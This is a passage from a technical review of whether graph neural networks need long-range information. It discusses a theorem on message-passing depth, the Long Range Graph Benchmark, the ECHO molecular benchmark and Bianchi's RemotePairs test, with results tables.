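There are more nodes further out, which partly makes up for this. Four steps away there are on average 81 nodes, and about 4 more of them belong to the node's own community than to the other. But random variation in that difference is about 9, even if the 81 nodes were independent. In general, the ratio of signal to noise at distance k is about

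$$\frac{(\gamma\Delta)^k}{\sqrt{\Delta^k}} = \kappa^{k/2}, \qquad \kappa = \gamma^2\Delta$$

Because κ is below 1 here (0.65), each ring of nodes carries less usable evidence than the one before. The evidence would grow with distance if κ were above 1.

Baranwal analyses a fixed rule that a message-passing network can carry out. It adds up the hints from all nodes within L steps, and gives those at distance k a weight that shrinks roughly as $\gamma^k$. For κ below 1, the error after L rounds differs from the error at any greater depth by at most

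$$C\,\kappa^{(L+1)/3}$$

where C depends on the model but not on the size of the graph. A depth proportional to log(1/ε) therefore brings the rule within ε of the error it would have with unlimited depth, whether the graph has a thousand nodes or a billion.

That isn't the same as coming within ε of the best achievable error. The rule treats hints from related nodes as independent, so extra rounds can slightly increase its error. In simulations with κ = 0.65, the error fell from 27.4% with no rounds to 22.2% after two, then rose to 23.7% after six. Belief propagation, which calculates the exact probabilities on a tree, reached 21.4% after six. With κ = 2.25, extra rounds helped much more, reducing the rule's error to 7.0% after four. For κ above 1, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, 16/(κ − 1) plus ε, again at a depth proportional to log(1/ε). This limit exceeds 100% unless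 κ is above 17.

The constants for κ below 1 are also loose. With κ = 0.65, the theorem guarantees an error within 0.01 of the limit only after about 45 rounds, but the simulated error levelled off after two or three.

The result also rests on strong assumptions:

- the two communities are equally likely, and their hints are mirror images of each other;
- every node has an informative hint;
- the average number of neighbours stays constant as the graph grows;
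- the weights come from the known probabilities, so nothing has to be learned.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that every node starts with evidence of its own. Each node also gets evidence from its neighbours, so distant evidence only refines its guess. If only a few nodes had evidence, many nodes would have none nearby. Baranwal leaves open the related case in which a few nodes reveal their true community.

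### Benchmarks called long-range

Dwivedi and colleagues published the Long Range Graph Benchmark in 2022 to test networks on tasks that need distant information. Two of its five tasks are to predict properties of peptides (short chains of amino acids), one concerns links between atoms in molecules, and two use images turned into graphs. In the first results, graph transformers beat message-passing networks, which suggested that the tasks did need distant information.

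A year later, Tönshoff and colleagues tuned the message-passing networks more carefully. As Bianchi recounts, three of them caught up with the transformer GraphGPS on both peptide tasks. On one of these tasks, most of the improvement came from replacing the last step, a linear function, with a small two-layer network, which doesn't let a node receive information from further away.

Kormann and colleagues also tested depth on the other peptide task, with similar results. A GIN's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right answers, was 59.3% with 2 rounds, 60.7% with 16 and 42.2% with 64. The prediction can still draw on the whole molecule because the readout combines all the atoms, but the network gained almost nothing from information about how distant parts of the molecule are connected.

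Progress on this task has also stopped. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 published models and found that results improved by 6.5% in the benchmark's first year, by 1.3% in the second and by no significant amount in the third.

Bamberger and colleagues (2025) measured range using derivatives, and Bianchi's influence profiles build on this idea. According to Miglior and colleagues, the analysis showed that only some of the benchmark's tasks need longer-range interactions and that the peptide tasks are effectively local.

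Kormann and colleagues object that such measures don't separate the network's behavior from what the data requires. A network that wrongly relies on a distant distractor has a long range even if the task is local. They also warn that averages can hide single important nodes. If a thousand nodes lie ten steps away and only one matters, the average influence at that distance is a thousandth of that node's influence.

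City-Networks, a dataset by Liang and colleagues (2026), avoids uncertainty about how far away the needed information lies by fixing the distance in advance. It consists of large, real road graphs, with up to 569,000 nodes, and a task whose answers depend on everything within a set radius. This makes it a good test of whether a network can use distant information, but not evidence of how often real tasks require it, because the designers chose the radius.

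### Molecules with 17 to 40 bonds from end to end

Miglior and colleagues built the ECHO benchmark partly from molecules. Its two chemical datasets contain about 170,000 and 196,000 molecules, with diameters from 17 to 40 and about 73 atoms on average. In ECHO-Charge, a network predicts the partial charge of every atom, which describes how the electrons are distributed over the molecule. In ECHO-Energy, it predicts the molecule's total energy. The correct values come from quantum-mechanical calculations that took more than ten minutes per molecule.

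ECHO also has three synthetic tasks on graphs with the same range of diameters: predicting the distance from a source, the distance to the farthest node, and the diameter. These tasks are designed to require information from distant nodes, and more rounds mostly helped. When predicting distances from a source, GRIT, which connects all pairs of nodes, was off by an average of 0.12 steps, compared with 2.1 for a GCN.

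Miglior and colleagues tested whether the chemical tasks also need long range by comparing networks with fewer than 10 rounds, 10 to 17 rounds and more than 17. On charges, most networks had about the same error in all three groups, and GCN and GIN got much worse with more than 17 rounds. On energies, the effect of the number of rounds varied from network to network. Miglior and colleagues conclude that networks need many rounds to do well, but their results for charges don't fit this.

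They also point out that an automatic search for the best settings tended to choose deep networks. The table gives the chosen depth and resulting error for eight of the networks. SWAN, like A-DGN, is designed to keep signals from fading. GINE is a GIN that also uses the type and length of each bond.

| Network | Rounds, charge | Error, charge (thousandths) | Rounds, energy | Error, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
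| SWAN | 38 | 6.1 | 25 | 12.6 |
| GraphGPS | 36 | 6.2 | 26 | 5.3 |
| A-DGN | 34 | 6.5 | 16 | 12.5 |
| GRIT | 32 | 7.1 | 8 | 25.5 |
| GINE | 22 | 7.2 | 31 | 23.6 |
| GCN | 8 | 8.4 | 9 | 28.1 |
| GCNII | 37 | 8.8 | 21 | 13.2 |
| GIN | 11 | 10.8 | 19 | 47.9 |

The three best networks at predicting charges are all deep, but depth alone doesn't explain the ranking. The GCN used 8 rounds, too few for any atom to receive information from its whole molecule, yet it beat GCNII, which used 37. GINE's error was a third lower than GIN's. Its greater depth may explain some of the difference, but Miglior and colleagues credit the bond information, which is available right next to each atom.

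GraphGPS predicted energies far more accurately than the other networks. It connects all pairs of atoms, but so does GRIT, which did worse than GCNII. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how far away the needed information lies, because the networks differ in many other ways.

### Identical surroundings in different molecules

Bianchi's RemotePairs test isolates the effect of distance by comparing atoms with the same surroundings. It uses networks trained on ECHO-Charge with one change to the atom labels, which originally included each atom's distance from the molecule's centre of mass. Bianchi removed this distance because it already contains information about the whole molecule.

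The test works as follows:

1. Find two atoms in different molecules whose surroundings match exactly within 2, 3 or 4 bonds. The atoms, the bonds and the rounded bond lengths must all agree.
2. Keep the pair only if the two atoms' true charges differ by more than a set threshold.
3. Ask a trained network which of the two atoms has the larger charge, first with both complete molecules and then with everything outside the matching surroundings cut away.

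After the cut, the two inputs are identical, so the network predicts the same charge for both atoms and scores 50%. Any accuracy above 50% with the complete molecules must come from atoms outside the matching part. GRIT scored 69% on average over the three radii. The table gives the accuracy with complete molecules at each radius and the average error over all atoms in the ordinary test set.

| Network | Match within 2 bonds | 3 bonds | 4 bonds | Error, all atoms (thousandths) |
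|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 77% | 65% | 65% | 5.9 |
| GatedGCN, 20 rounds | 74% | 59% | 54% | 6.0 |
| GraphGPS | 70% | 61% | 61% | 6.4 |
| GatedGCN, 3 rounds | 52% | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| Stable-ChebNet | 66% | 54% | 54% | 7.8 |

The GatedGCN with three rounds scored exactly 50% when the surroundings matched within 3 or 4 bonds, as the round limit requires. Of the nine networks in the full comparison, all but this one did reliably better with the complete molecules. So atoms more than four bonds away contain useful information about charge, and trained networks use some of it.

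They don't contain much of it, however. The GatedGCN with three rounds had an average error only 15% higher than the one with 20, and it beat Stable-ChebNet, which reaches 20 bonds. Comparing pairs of atoms directly, without a network, gives a similar result. For each radius, Bianchi selected about 333 pairs with matching surroundings before looking at their charges. The charges differed by more than the threshold in 35% of pairs that matched within 2 bonds, 21% within 3 and 17% within 4.

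Only 240 pairs passed the test's threshold, and 55 of them had a match within 4 bonds. The test also can't distinguish information 5 bonds away from information 25 bonds away, so it is evidence that the networks need more than four rounds, but not that they need the 17 to 40 that ECHO's diameters suggest. Some of the differences in charge may come from nearby features missing from the networks' input, such as the angles between bonds.

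### Distance in bonds and distance in space

The strongest argument that predictions about molecules need information from distant atoms comes from physics. Electric forces act at any distance, and the energy between two charges falls only by half when the distance doubles. Miglior and colleagues stress that a molecule's total energy includes the interactions among all its electrons and nuclei, so it is not a sum of separate energies for each atom.

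Distant atoms always have some effect, but it may be small because the positive and negative partial charges in most molecules largely cancel when seen from far away. Whether the remainder matters depends on the accuracy required. Miglior and colleagues cite work in which charge errors between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of an electron's charge noticeably affected later simulations. The best average error on ECHO-Charge is about six thousandths of an electron's charge, at least 60 times larger. A contribution from distant atoms that barely changes today's scores could therefore be essential to reaching the accuracy such simulations need.

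The number of bonds between two atoms is also a poor guide to how strongly they interact. A long molecule can fold so that atoms 30 bonds apart almost touch. ECHO's graphs have edges only for bonds, so a message between those atoms needs 30 rounds. The network also receives each atom's distance from the centre of mass, which gives some information about the molecule's shape, but two atoms at the same distance can still be on opposite sides. If a designer who knows the shape adds edges between atoms that are close in space, the same message takes one round. The claim by Kormann and colleagues is about sensibly built graphs, and a graph of bonds alone may not be sensible for atoms that interact because they are close in space. Forces between atoms far apart in space remain long-range even with the added edges.
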